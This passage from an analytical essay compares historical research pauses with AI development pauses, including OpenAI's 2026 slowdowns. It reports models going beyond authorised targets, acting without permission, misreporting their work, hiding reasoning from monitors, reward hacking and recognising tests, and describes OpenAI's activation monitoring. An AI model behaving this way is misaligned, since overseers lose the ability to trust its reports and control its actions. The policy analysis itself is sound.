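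Weapons research continued during the moratorium. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), a Los Alamos report by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, describes 35 secret experiments that the laboratory conducted in that period, with nuclear yields so small that the government did not count them as tests. France never joined the moratorium and exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after 34 months, and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed within two weeks. President Kennedy said the following March that the Soviets had been preparing in secret for many months while their diplomats negotiated. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, more than in any other year. Weapons designers had kept working during the pause and had three years of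 ideas to try out. People who worry about overhang expect a roughly similar surge after an AI pause.

Still, during the moratorium the United States started a large research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, and the negotiators learned where they disagreed. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed underground tests, and weapons development continued. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

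The limits on nuclear testing are the closest precedent for a pause by the United States and China, because the main parties were military rivals and each feared that the other would cheat. Large training runs are a little like atmospheric tests, since they need buildings and power supplies that outsiders can see. Research on better algorithms is more like underground testing, which is harder to detect. A treaty that covered only large training runs would be easier to keep, but developers would probably shift their effort to algorithms.

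### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two laboratories disclosed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine flu researchers promised in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but they did not resume it until a year later.

A broader stop followed in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories. The White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue.

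The government used the time to decide on rules. It commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and an advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework under which a panel would review proposals for such research before the department funded them. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months. By early 2019 the panel had approved new work at the two laboratories that set off the dispute in 2011.

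The pause was easy to enforce because one organisation paid for much of the work and could read the researchers' progress reports. It did not apply to research with private or foreign funding, and it was not always clear which research it covered. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether a grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan fell under the pause, and decided that it did not. Critics still dispute that decision. A limit on "frontier" AI would raise the same sort of argument, with far more money depending on the answer.

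| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Gain-of-function | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who had to stop** | A small, mostly academic field | Three governments | Researchers with US federal grants | Several companies in at least two countries, with others months behind |
| **What they stood to lose** | Scientific credit | Military advantage | Grants and scientific credit | Very large profits and perhaps military advantage |
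| **Whether others could see a breach** | After publication | In the atmosphere, but often not underground | In grant reports | In large training runs, but often not in small experiments |
| **Length** | 7 months | 34 months | 38 months | No joint pause yet |
| **How it ended** | A planned conference and safety rules | A burst of tests, then a partial ban | Case-by-case review | |

### What followed the 2023 letter

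No leading developer announced a pause in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct an early draft of the letter, which had claimed otherwise. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May, within the six months the letter had proposed for the pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

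Some signatories were soon competing to build AI themselves. Elon Musk registered xAI in the same month as the letter, and the company released its first model, Grok, in November. Stability AI, whose chief executive Emad Mostaque had signed, released a language model in April. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, instead went on to lead the international group of experts that wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025, the institute published a new demand, for a prohibition on superintelligence.

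A year after the letter, the institute acknowledged that companies had invested heavily in ever larger systems instead of pausing. The letter's supporters credit it with making governments treat AI as urgent, which is plausible, since Britain held the first international AI safety summit seven months later. But nobody can say how much of the change was due to the letter, because GPT-4 had itself alarmed people, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a separate statement about the risk of extinction.

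The 2023 open letter calling for a pause drew criticism. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called it virtue signalling. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others thought it dramatised a science-fiction future and distracted from harm AI was already doing. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

Berg's 10 co-signatories were among the people who would have to stop their work, whereas most of the tens of thousands who signed the 2023 pause letter had no frontier training to give up. Berg's letter also described two kinds of experiment that any biologist could recognise. The pause letter covered the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody had an agreed way to measure whether a model in training would be more powerful.

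### OpenAI's stops in the summer of 2026

Companies eventually paused parts of their work, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

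The attack on Hugging Face led to a larger pause. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models intended for release, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

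In that time, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from one another and from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, so that detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses a substantial amount of computing power, about 20% as much as the activity it covers.

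But the slowdown was hard for outsiders to assess as a pause. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI had not said when it began or when normal speed would return. TechSpot also wondered how much Senator Bernie Sanders, who had threatened Senate action about a week earlier, had influenced the company.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card on 3 September 2026, only 16 days after announcing the slowdown. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new model never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had been working on alignment long before August, so the two-week pause can't explain much of it.

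### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done. It would also go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

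Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe inside the company too. "But when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", she said (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

OpenAI lost a product launch through this decision, which shows that an alignment test can stop a release. It also shows that progress can be fragile, because GPT-6 Astra had scored very well on that same skill, staying within authorised limits, a few weeks before.

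OpenAI continued work on its other models. On 26 October, four weeks after the cancellation, it published safety results for a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and outside testers received access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a release date of 17 November, so customers waited 50 days after the cancellation for a more advanced model.

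The outside testing did some good. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when OpenAI turned off the separate filters that normally block them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request.

It is less clear whether the wait produced a better-aligned model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own safety document, which shows that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had sunk GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean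 OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests become more misleading over time. Matching GPT-6 Astra on most tests is a modest result, though OpenAI did strengthen its monitoring.

### Delaying a release and pausing training

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company had been using it internally. A developer can keep such a model from the public for months and still let it write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Delaying a release therefore does little to slow recursive self-improvement, though it protects customers and anyone they might harm.

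Gan's model of an AI agreement separates two dangers, which helps to explain the difference between pausing training and holding back a release. The first comes from using a system of a given capability, and it accumulates with every month of use. The second comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties. A pause in training removes the second danger, while the first keeps accumulating, but more slowly as safety research advances. Holding back a release leaves the second danger in place and only reduces the first, because fewer people can use the system but it can still do harm inside the company.

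A delayed release could even speed up research, because serving customers and doing research use the same chips. Suppose a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety, as in Gan's main scenario, and the other 45% for customers. If holding back a popular model freed a fifth of the customers' share, capability research could use 59% of compute instead of 50%. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research would go about 9% faster. If customers kept using an older model, the company would free no chips. Over a longer period, a delay would also reduce the income the company needs to buy more chips.

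| Company's decision | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Public use of one model | Internal use and all training |
| Suspend internal access | Staff use of one model | Training and the use of other models |
| Pause reinforcement learning | One stage of training | Pretraining and the use of existing models |
| Delay pretraining | The start of a new base model | Further training of existing models |

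OpenAI did the first three of these between July and September, and Anthropic's delay until January is an example of the last. None of them stopped frontier development at either company. To slow recursive self-improvement, a company would have to limit the internal use of its newest models. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this briefly.

### Employees who doubt that their models can be released

For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released.

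The sources gave two technical reasons, which were that reinforcement learning makes models better at cheating for rewards and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Some insiders think these problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating a compromise, in which the companies would use future frontier models only internally and offer the public narrower products based on them. This would reduce misuse by outsiders, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The compromise would leave the most capable systems with a few companies, where fewer people could examine them, and it would not slow recursive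 self-improvement or prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

Unreleased models can be useful for research. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

The Axios report is serious evidence of how staff feel, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are. Its sources are anonymous, worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and it includes no test results that outsiders could check. However, neither company denied the account in its reply. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Some employees told Axios they fear executives will choose profit instead.

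### Which pauses held

The two biological pauses held until the people who had called them ended them. Both covered a short list of experiments and led to rules under which work could resume. Scientists had little to gain from secretly breaking the 1974 moratorium, and in 2014 the NIH could enforce its pause by withholding money. The nuclear test moratorium had no agreed text or means of verification, and it ended when one side decided to resume testing. The treaty that replaced it lasted because it covered only tests that each side could detect.

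This fits what political scientists would expect. Gan cites work from the 1980s which found that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. Gan also notes that past agreements on nuclear arms, the ozone layer and climate all relied on terms that the parties could check. A pause between the United States and China would have few parties and a large shared stake, but it would lack terms that both could check, at least for small-scale research.

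Matthew Barnett fears that a temporary pause would be hard to end, and some past pauses did overrun. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and an American suspension offered for one year lasted almost three. But all of these pauses ended, and the one that caused the most trouble ended too suddenly rather than too late.

A few cases chosen because they are famous can't prove much. Counting all three historical pauses as successes is generous to the test moratorium. Even then, if they were a random sample, a true success rate of only 37% would produce three successes about one time in twenty. The sample isn't random, because people forget appeals that nobody followed. Adding one more case can also change the pattern. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems, but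 in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two.

It is also hard to know what any pause prevented. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than Berg feared, so the moratorium may not have prevented any accidents, though nobody could have known that in 1974. Neither a bomb nor a virus could help design its successor, so these cases don't show what to do about an AI model that a company has stopped selling but still uses for research.
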